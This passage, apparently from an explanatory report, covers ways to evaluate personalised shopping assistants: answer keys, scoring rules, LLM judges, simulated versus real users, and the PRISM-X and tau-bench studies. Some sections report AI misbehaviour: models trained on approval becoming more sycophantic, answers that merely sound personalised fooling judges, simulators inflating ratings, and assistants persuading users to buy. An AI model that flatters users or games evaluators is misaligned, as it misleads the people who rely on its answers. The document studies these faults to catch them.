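*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) checked how reliable such extracts are. Llama-3.3-70B listed lasting facts and preferences for 77 users, 47 of them real, and people judged whether the conversations supported each entry. They found fault with an additional 22% of entries when the conversations were real. Of the entries they were unsure about, 54% drew too much from thin evidence, such as "is learning French" from a single translation request. Another 16% presented the content of a task as a fact about the user. In one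 case, the model recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter.

A test with such entries in its key would penalise an assistant for rightly ignoring them. Checking the key first reduces this problem. In a trial with 250 entries, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% after a small model trained on people's verdicts flagged weak entries and they were revised.

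The answer key also needs to record the strength and scope of each preference, or a marker will wrongly fail an answer that recommends leather boots for Ana's brother. The test request mustn't reveal the preference being tested, as "Which vegan boots are durable?" would.

### Forty-five conditions out of fifty

Suppose ten shoppers each make a request with five conditions, two hard and three soft. The assistant meets 45 of the 50 conditions, or 90%. How good that is depends on where the five misses fall:

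| The five misses | Conditions met | Requests fully met | Weighted score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft conditions, in five requests | 90% | 50% | 94% | 83% |
| Hard conditions, in five requests | 90% | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Every condition of one request | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weighted score counts a hard condition three times as much as a soft one. The gated score for a request is zero if the answer fails any hard condition. Otherwise, it is the share of soft conditions the answer meets.

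In the second row, half the shoppers got something they can't accept, yet the weighted score drops only to 83% because of the same flaw that let a leather boot win Ana's weighted sum. The gated score filters first and weighs afterwards, so it is probably the best single number for a shopping assistant. It depends on correct labels, because one mild preference mislabeled as a hard requirement can make a whole request fail. Developers can still break down the plain share of conditions met to see which kinds of condition fail.

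Dai and colleagues exclude checks with no clear result from CARTBench's pass rates and report separately how many checks they could settle. Without that second figure, an assistant could raise its pass rate by being vague.

### How far to trust the percentage

A different set of requests would have given a different score. For a pass rate p on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

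CARTBench has 169 cases. If an assistant passes 90% of them, the margin of error is 4.5 points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85.5% to 94.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If two assistants are tested on separate sets of 169 cases and both score about 90%, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Testing both on the same cases and comparing their results case by case usually narrows the margin.

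Criteria for the same reply tend to pass or fail together, so CARTBench's 1,328 criteria carry less information than 1,328 separate cases would. Treating them as separate cases would give a margin of error of 1.6 points, which is too small. The margin also covers only sampling error. It leaves out errors in the answer key, a biased judge and an unrealistic simulated user, any of which may matter more.

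### Pass or fail, or a five-point scale

PrefEval marks each written answer as following the preference or not. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark with more detailed scoring. It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each, and an LLM judge scores every open answer from 1 to 5 on awareness (whether it recognises the preference), alignment (whether its content fits the preference) and quality (whether it is useful at all).

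This is roughly how the two methods would mark answers to Ana's request for hiking boots:

| Answer | Pass or fail | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Only leather boots | Fail | 1 |
| Three leather-free pairs and one leather pair | Fail | 2 |
| Only leather-free pairs | Pass | 4 |
| Only leather-free pairs, with reasons centred on her ban | Pass | 5 |

The scale separates a careless answer from a hopeless one, which helps a developer see progress. It also scores different kinds of preference differently. If Ana merely prefers brown to black, an answer offering both colours gets 3, whereas one that includes a single leather pair among good ones gets 2.

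But an average score can hide failures. An assistant that always scores 3 has the same mean as one that alternates between 1 and 5, but the second repeatedly recommends leather boots to people who ruled them out. It would be safer to report the share of answers scoring 4 or more and the share scoring 1 or 2.

The awareness scale has a worse problem, because every score above 1 requires the answer to mention the preference. An assistant that leaves out leather boots without saying why could therefore get the lowest mark, even though it did what Ana wanted. It could score well by opening every reply with her ban on leather. The top alignment score also requires the answer to centre on the preference, which is wrong for a mild liking. Used alone, this rubric would reward some over-personalisation.

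### What RealPref found

RealPref also shows how much question format can affect scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56% of the multiple-choice questions right without seeing any conversation history, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

In one question, a user who finds gym routines dull asks for ways to stay active, and the options are gym classes, a home workout programme, a weightlifting schedule and community dance events. The three wrong answers resemble one another, so a model can guess that the odd one out is probably right. When Guo and colleagues asked about one option at a time, the model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If PrefEval's multiple-choice questions have the same flaw, models got some of them right by guessing.

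The models differed most clearly on open answers, where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored well ahead of the other five. Scores generally fell as users expressed their preferences less directly, from a plain statement to hints spread over several conversations. The fall was statistically reliable for the two GPT-5 models but not for Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-235B, perhaps because those two seldom followed preferences in the first place.

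Longer histories also lowered scores for most models. With 142,000 tokens of history, the GPT-5 models did worse when much of the unrelated chat came after the preference than when it was spread throughout the history.

Three of each user's 13 preferences never appear in the history, so the assistant has to infer them from the others. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products. Models did worse on these inferred preferences than on those in the history. A reminder to consider the user's preferences helped, but the GPT-5 models still scored lower on inferred preferences with the reminder than on the others without it. This part of the test is debatable, because a user who has these standards for cosmetics may not have them for floor cleaner, and an assistant that assumes they do is overreaching.

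### What it means when a judge agrees with people

For 100 of RealPref's scores, the correlation between the LLM judge and a human rater was 0.88. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scored every answer exactly one point higher than the person did would still have a correlation of 1.

Raw agreement can mislead too. Suppose two markers each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

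κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Even a high kappa has limited meaning. RealPref's human markers were members of the research project and had the same written preference, request, answer and rubric as the judge. Their agreement shows that a model can apply the rubric much as a careful person would. In CARTBench, an expert agreed with 99.7% of the judge's labels, but both worked from the same criteria. Nobody asked users in either case whether the answers were good.

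Agreement is lower when the question is more open. Zhang, Liu and August asked people and five models which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request. Average kappa was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and 0.30 between models and people. People marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, and the models marked 40–60%. A panel of several models would look reliable here because its members agree, but they would still share a tendency to personalise too much.

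The same researchers then compared personalised answers with generic ones. People judged 55% of the personalised answers to be no better, and every LLM judge rated personalisation more highly than people did. The strongest judge's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.33 correlation among the three human markers. The markers were scoring on behalf of users they had never met, so some of their disagreement may be unavoidable. The judges' inflated scores for personalisation are therefore stronger evidence against them than the low correlation is.

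A judge can also give a high personalisation score to an answer that only sounds personalised. In *APM* (2026), a study of how models adapt their style to users, researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. The judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%. This judge was easy to fool because it had no user profile to compare the answer with. Even so, a developer who asks a model "How personalised is this answer?" may reward phrases like "Knowing how much you love the outdoors".

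*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with the users themselves. The researchers built a research tool for scientists, and 21 computer scientists rated its outputs. Four LLM judges then had to predict which outputs these users disliked. Each disliked output came with two that the same user liked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge reliably beat that, even with worked examples and a definition of the fault. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing one liked output that was similar in style to the disliked one, and research reports are harder to assess than products such as boots.

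LLM judges are therefore most useful for narrow questions with visible evidence, such as whether the product record lists suede. A developer can test a judge by having it rescore the same answers against another user's preferences. If the scores barely fall, they reflect something other than how well the answers fit the user's preferences.

### Replacing simulated customers with 451 people

Most of the conversational tests so far used a model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this substitution in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant helps customers change flights or return orders. Each of the 165 tasks gives the customer a goal and some facts, and the assistant has to follow the company's rules.

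The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers and collected three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The assistant was GPT-5.2 in every case, so any difference came from the customer.

To compare simulated customers with real ones, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six measures. Four cover how customers behave, one covers how often the assistant succeeds with them on tasks of similar difficulty, and one covers how they rate it afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, which is a realistic ceiling for simulators.

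| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information they give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Assistant's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, but it includes things that hardly matter for preference fidelity, such as how often a customer uses dashes. Ratings account for almost another quarter, and they matter because a simulator that gives overly high ratings will hide an assistant's mistakes.

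When asked for a name and postcode, one person in the transcripts typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while the simulator needed three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. When the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", but GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do.

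Simulated customers like these are easier to serve than people. The assistant succeeded with people 63.6% of the time and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. Their habit of giving information too early does the most damage to a test of elicitation. If a simulated Ana opens with her budget, her foot width and her views on suede, an assistant that never asks a question will look as good as one that asks well.

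Simulators also gave more generous ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations using the same survey as the people. On a three-step question about whether the assistant seemed human, its ratings averaged 1.1 steps higher than theirs. Its ratings were also much higher for willingness to use the assistant again, but slightly lower for whether the task had succeeded.

τ-bench's automatic score didn't match people's judgement either. It checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. People considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that this check failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. Part of the mismatch comes from known errors in the benchmark, and some people may have been satisfied because they didn't notice a mistake. A shopper can be just as happy with a boot that contains hidden leather, so a test needs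 both the facts about the product and the user's opinion.

Better general models weren't reliably better at simulating users. GPT-5 scored 72.4, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Four models built specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Telling GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated made it act more like people in some ways, but it expressed too much uncertainty and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

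The people were also acting, with no flight to change and nothing to lose if the assistant failed. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard badly acted conversations, and a check against one author's labels showed that it wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good ones. If it tended to reject terse or uncooperative people, the real gap is wider than the study found.

Studies using other methods also find that simulated users are imperfect substitutes for real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulators with customers in 2,790 real sales conversations, using verified purchase records. After a sales pitch, simulated customers continued deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the simulator changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with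 simulated users overstated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an assistant tested only in simulation may fail some groups of users without anyone noticing.

### Why several simulators can all be wrong

Agreement between several simulators is only weak evidence that a test result is right, because they can share the same errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared their answers with real survey results. About 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Averaging the models' answers removes the rest but not this shared part, which also doesn't show up as disagreement between the models.

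Suppose three simulators estimate an assistant's success rate at 74%, 75% and 76%, but it succeeds with only 60% of real users. The estimates agree closely, but all are about 15 points too high.

Comparisons between assistants can still be correct despite this error. If a second assistant scores 65% in simulation and 50% with people, the error cancels and the first assistant's lead of 10 points is correct. Similarly, in the surveys, 65% of the error that the models shared was the same in every country, so it disappeared when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's figure from another's. Disagreement between models was also a better sign of error in these differences than in single figures. An invalid difference showed more disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single figures.

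The warning still missed many invalid estimates, which Zerhoudi defined as those off by more than ten percentage points. Of the differences he could settle, 64% had invalid estimates. Setting aside the fifth with the most disagreement for human checking lowered the share to 55% among the rest.

These were survey answers, and it isn't known whether errors cancel as well in conversations. There is good reason to doubt that they do in tests of preference elicitation. Suppose an assistant that asks good questions succeeds with 60% of real users and one that asks nothing succeeds with 40%. A simulated user that volunteers all its preferences might raise both to 75%, erasing the difference the test was meant to measure.

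### When simulation is worth using

Simulated users are still useful because they are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and a developer can repeat the same test after every change. A simulated Ana can try two assistants without knowing anything about boot widths either time, whereas a real Ana would have learned about them from the first. Developers can also test how an assistant handles an allergy without putting anyone at risk. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulators given user profiles ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing.

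Evaluators also need to check the simulator, first for whether it follows its own instructions. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of the runs counted as successes. If the simulated Ana accepts a leather boot despite her ban, the assistant may get credit for a sale the real Ana would have refused. A checker should therefore compare each transcript with the user's profile as well as grade the assistant.

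Developers can test their checks on simulated users by planting faults in the simulators. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault. Some simulators pursued the wrong goal, some lost their hard requirements, and others approved broken work or favoured one assistant. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism.

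The researchers' own measures check whether simulated users rank assistants as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the user it simulates. Together, these measures caught all ten faults. But the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, and a fault counted as caught if the score on any one measure reliably fell. The measures were also much better at detecting a faulty simulator than at picking out faulty conversations. With a cut-off strict enough to admit only 5% of conversations with a fault in the user's goals, requirements or manner, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

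Comparing simulated and real users only as groups can hide individual failures. The ordinary simulator's conversations ran longer than real users' did, so forcing it to stop early made the simulated group look more realistic, even though individual simulated users were leaving before they had checked the work. The individual level matters most when testing preference fidelity. A developer could delete "no leather" from the simulated Ana's instructions and see whether the checker detects the change.

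None of this replaces a comparison with people, but that comparison can be fairly small. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every subject. The developer should report whether the assistants rank the same with people as with simulators. Anyone who tunes the simulator to match human conversations should keep a separate set of conversations for testing it, or the match will look better than it is.

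Detecting a smaller simulator error requires a larger human sample. With 100 independent human conversations, a success rate of 63.6% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a simulated rate of 77.8% is too high, but a 5-point overstatement would probably go unnoticed.

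## Testing personalisation with real users

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user can't report what happens after the conversation ends. Only Ana can find out whether the boots hurt after a day's walking, whether she minds that the assistant remembered details about her feet, and whether she wants to use the assistant again in November.

Tests with real users can also show whether personalisation helps at all. Users compare the personalised assistant with a control, the same assistant without any personal information. They mustn't know which is which, because someone who has been told that an assistant is personalised will look for signs that it is.

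### Four models and 530 people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a large test of this kind. In 2023, 1,500 people had described how they wanted an AI model to behave, then rated answers from 21 models. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that knew nothing about them.
- The pooled model was the base model after fine-tuning on everyone's ratings from 2023.
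- The individual model had the same kind of training, but it also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's own ratings.
- The profile model had no extra training and received a description of the person in its prompt. Some people's descriptions gave only facts such as age, gender and employment. Others added a summary that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences and old conversations.

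Each person completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed one message, saw all four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for each per week. The models had anonymous labels and appeared in random positions.

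| Model | Picked after the first answer | Odds ratio against base | Rating against base | Average first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 306 characters |
| Profile in prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | 262 characters |

People picked the profile model about 80 times for every 100 times they picked the base model, which knew nothing about them (an odds ratio of about 0.8). The models ranked in the same order after the full conversations.

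Individual training added little to pooled training. The difference in first picks could be due to chance, and the difference in ratings was about 1.5 points out of 100. People said they would pay 10 cents a week more for the individual model, but they didn't actually have to pay. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have suited these people, since its training data included their own ratings and they may have raised similar topics again.

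Technical failures almost hid this result. Some answers never arrived because the servers were overloaded, and a failure on the first message cut a model's rating by about 56 points. The pooled model happened to fail most often, so without a correction for failures, the individual model's lead over it would have been about 4 points, nearly three times the corrected lead.

The study measured how much people liked conversations, which is different from whether an answer met their conditions.

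### Why the profile did worse than nothing

Answer length explains much of the profile model's poor result. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. The profile model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which alone would give an odds ratio of about 0.82 (1.57 to the power of −0.44), close to the observed 0.80. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile model's disadvantage in picks and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

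The trained models' answers were 49 characters longer than the base model's, and that difference alone would give an odds ratio of about 1.25. This accounts for most of the pooled model's lead and about half of the individual model's. In the researchers' own analysis, the individual model kept a significant lead after adjusting for length, so learning from a person's own ratings seems to have helped a little beyond making answers longer.

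Adjusting for length can hide real improvements. If an assistant adds a sentence explaining boot widths, that sentence makes the answer both longer and more useful, and the adjustment removes some of the credit for it. A cleaner test would be to ask every version for answers of about the same length, then repeat the comparison with no limit.

The type of profile probably mattered too. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal and mostly report them together, but the average rating was 52 with demographic facts alone and 59 with the fuller summary. The individual model averaged 65, about 6 points above the base model, so the base model must also have averaged about 59. By this rough calculation, the fuller summary made almost no difference, and the harm came from the demographic facts, which in Ana's case (her age and job) wouldn't tell an assistant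 much about her feet.

None of this shows that memory makes ChatGPT or Claude worse. The researchers tested the profile prompts on small open models, and they say they didn't optimise the prompts and would expect better results from the strongest models.

### Training for approval

An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. The trained models were more sycophantic than the other two (by 0.50 points), more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.63) and more specific (by 0.46). They were also slightly less willing to take a position.

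People gave higher ratings when the first three traits were stronger. With length held constant, an extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for friend-like behaviour. If these links are causal, sycophancy and friend-like behaviour account for a little under 2 points of the roughly 7-point gap between the trained and untrained models, and specificity accounts for slightly more.

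A developer who releases whichever version people like best will tend to release a more flattering one. To catch this, the test needs some questions with known answers. An assistant that agrees with a user's mistake on these questions should fail them, even if the user rates it highly.

### When measures of preference disagree

People rated and ranked the options at the end of the same round, but their ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 68.8% of the time. Their ratings and willingness to pay agreed 72.3% of the time. An assistant is unlikely to predict someone's favourite more reliably than that person's own answers agree with each other.

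Behaviour was a much poorer guide. The researchers recorded which model people spoke to first, how many messages they sent and how much they typed. These signals matched people's stated favourite in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% for random picks from four models. People clearly preferred the pooled model to the base model, but they didn't write more to it. People may also write more to a bad assistant because they have to keep correcting it.

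Asking people whether an answer feels personalised isn't a good way to test personalisation. The model that people found most personalised was also their favourite 79.4% of the time, so the two judgements may have measured much the same thing. People even found the base model, which knew nothing about them, more personalised than the one with their profile.

### A simulated twin for each person

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the person's real conversations, and in the other, after holding its own.

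Both versions recovered the overall order of the models fairly well, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with people's overall preferences, though a high correlation is easier to get with only four models. The twin given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

The twin was less successful at predicting individual choices. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% of the time after holding its own conversations. The second figure is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

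One reason is that the twin strongly favoured whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last one best in 7.2%, while people showed only a slight preference for the last position. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias mostly cancelled out across the group, but it distorted many individual rankings. The twin might help a developer choose between two methods, but it can't predict whether Ana would prefer boot A or boot B.

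The twins also flattered the models far more than people did. They tended to discuss general topics such as universal basic income, whereas people brought up recent news.

### What people will accept

After the comparison, participants rated six ways an AI model could learn about them, scoring each from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and the control it left them. Active methods, in which people deliberately provide the information, averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for passive methods, in which the system gets it without their doing anything.

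| Method | Type | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Age, gender, education and similar facts | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | Passive | 36 |

The camera accounts for part of the gap. Without it, the passive average would be about 58. Chat history, which is closest to how assistants' memory works today, scored about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. People can evidently find it useful and still feel that it takes some control away from them.

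If the assistant asks Ana to confirm the wide fit it inferred, she takes an active part in that entry too.

When participants were shown what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But 46.8% changed something when the researchers invited them to edit the text. Some edits only tidied the wording, while others softened a rule or added an exception. An assistant that only asks "Is this still right?" would probably miss some changes that users would make if they could edit the record.

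### Following people for longer

PRISM-X took each person about 52 minutes. That is enough time to notice that an answer is pleasant, but not to get tired of an assistant that keeps mentioning the same hobby.

*Tailored to you* had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier sessions, or one with a summary of an intake survey. Because the survey version had personal information from the first day, the design can separate the effect of having that information from the effect of building it up over time.

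In *MemUse* (2026), forty people kept a diary with an AI companion between November 2025 and February 2026, and each of their 1,872 sessions was randomly assigned one of seven memory set-ups. This allows comparisons between set-ups for the same person, but it can't show how using a single set-up for months would affect people, because everyone used a mixture.

The study's satisfaction analysis also excluded nine people whose ratings hardly varied, under a rule set in advance. They may not have taken the ratings seriously, or memory may have made no difference to their satisfaction. In the second case, excluding them would exaggerate memory's average effect. If memory raised satisfaction by 0.5 points for the 29 people who remained and had no effect on the other nine, the average increase for all 38 would be 0.38 points.

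In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 people reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as a proactive assistant adapted to them over several sessions. People can also come to like an assistant more because they get used to it. To rule this out, a comparison group has to spend the same number of sessions with a version that never adapts.

### Clicks, purchases, returns and corrections

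Once an assistant is in use, its developer gets behavioural data from everyone, including people who would never join a study. Each signal has an innocent explanation and a worrying one:

| What Ana does | What it may show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a boot | It interests her | She may be checking whether it contains leather |
| Buys it | It seemed good enough to pay for | The assistant may have talked her into it |
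| Returns it | Something was wrong | She may have ordered two sizes to compare |
| Keeps it | It suits her | Returning it may have been too much trouble |
| Corrects the assistant | Exactly which condition it missed | Many people leave without saying anything |

Purchases are easy to count, and assistants can increase them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, mostly because more people bought something. The comparison group had no live help, so the result shows the value of help but provides little evidence about personalisation. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of better information from that of persuasion, and Salvi and colleagues' study of sponsored books shows how much persuasion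 alone can influence choices.

Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, but an average can hide problems among the extra buyers. If sales rise by 16.3% because more people buy, the extra purchases make up 14% of the total. If customers return 10% of ordinary purchases and 20% of the extra ones, the overall return rate rises only from 10% to 11.4%. Return rates also miss problems that appear after the return period ends, such as boots that start to hurt on a long walk.

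Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes a trial in which a company tested its own sales agent on 100 websites. The paper came out before its own refund period had ended, so its revenue figures aren't yet good evidence, but parts of the design are worth copying:

- Each visitor stayed in the same group for the whole trial.
- Before it began, the researchers ran an A/A test, which compares two groups that get the same treatment. A difference between them reveals a fault in the assignment or the data, and two of the 100 sites failed.
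- The main comparison counted everyone in a group, including visitors who never opened the chat. People who open a chat are probably keener to buy in the first place, so counting only them would credit the agent with sales it didn't cause.
- Revenue excluded refunds and cancellations.

Some failures go unnoticed. If the assistant never uses Ana's wide-fit entry, for example, she doesn't see the answer it would have led to. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) therefore proposes randomising whether the assistant uses a stored memory. Comparing the results with and without the memory shows whether it helps.

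### What consumer surveys add

A survey can reach people who gave up on an assistant and no longer appear in its data. *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and the US. Of those who had received irrelevant suggestions, 69% stopped using the assistant and searched elsewhere. Nosto, which commissioned the survey, sells software to online shops and benefits from the message that relevance matters. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that users who make no corrections are satisfied.

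Other surveys measure different things. In Gartner (2026), at most 11% of 322 US consumers would let AI make a purchase decision, even for cheap household goods. That measures willingness to delegate, which could be low even if the recommendations were excellent. The consultancy L.E.K. (2026) found that only 4% of people who don't shop with AI gave a past bad experience as the reason. But people who have never tried an assistant can't have had a bad experience with one, so the figure is weak evidence of how often assistants go wrong.

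Reports of regret and rejection from autumn 2026 need even more care. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes a SmartCustomer survey in which some people regretted following AI's advice. People also regret purchases they chose by themselves, so a useful survey would cover both kinds and include questions about a specific recent purchase. Someone who regretted one purchase out of fifty and someone who regretted their only purchase would both answer yes to "Have you ever regretted it?"

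A high rejection rate isn't necessarily a bad sign either. If an assistant shows Ana three suitable pairs and she buys one, she has rejected two-thirds of its suggestions.

### A test plan for Ana's assistant

The developer should compare three versions of the assistant. The plain version has no memory. The general version also has no memory, but it is instructed to ask about fit, check materials and include delivery in the price. The personal version has the same instructions and the user's record. PRISM-X shows why the general version is needed. Without it, the developer would attribute to the record improvements that come from the instructions and help all users.

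1. **Write down the answer key.** Recruit people who have used the assistant for some weeks and need boots. Before they see any recommendations, have them list their firm limits and what they would give up. Some won't know about width, so a shop assistant should measure their feet and keep the result for marking.

2. **Compare first recommendations blind.** Each person makes one request and sees an answer from every version, in random order and at similar length. The personal version mustn't write "since you avoid leather", which would give it away. People pick a favourite, rate each answer and say which boots they would buy. A checker then compares every boot with the answer key and the product record.

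3. **Give each person one version for three months.** A full conversation teaches people about width, so they can't try a second version afresh. Run an A/A test beforehand, then randomly assign people to the general or the personal version and count everyone assigned.

4. **Ask again after the boots have been worn.** Six weeks after delivery, ask whether the boots pinched, let in water or turned out to contain leather. When people return for something else, count how often they have to repeat what the record already contains.

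5. **Leave out a mild preference at random.** In one request out of ten, the personal version could ignore a soft preference such as colour. Over many users, this shows whether using such entries helps. The developer should never do this with an allergy or another hard constraint.

The smaller the effect, the more people the test needs. If 60% of people prefer one version to another, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it. In PRISM-X, about 53% of those who picked either trained model chose the individual one. Detecting a preference that small would take roughly 2,600 comparisons. For the three-month stage, suppose 70% of people with the general version end up with boots that they keep and that meet all their limits. Detecting a rise to 75% takes about 1,250 people in each group.

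Before the test starts, the developer should also write down what would justify releasing the personal version. A sensible rule is to release it only if more people end up with boots that meet their limits, and the assistant doesn't break hard constraints or agree with false beliefs more often. Higher ratings alone shouldn't justify a release.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
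| People like the personal version more, but it meets no more of their limits | Its answers are warmer or more flattering | Check it on questions with known answers |
| The general version beats the plain one, and the record adds nothing | The assistant ignores the record, or good questions make it unnecessary | Test whether it can recall and use each entry |
| The personal version meets more limits, but people like it less | It mentions private facts or shows too few options | Ask people what put them off |
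| People are happy at first, but many report sore feet after six weeks | It inferred the wrong width or trusted a bad listing | Compare the record and the listing with the measured feet |
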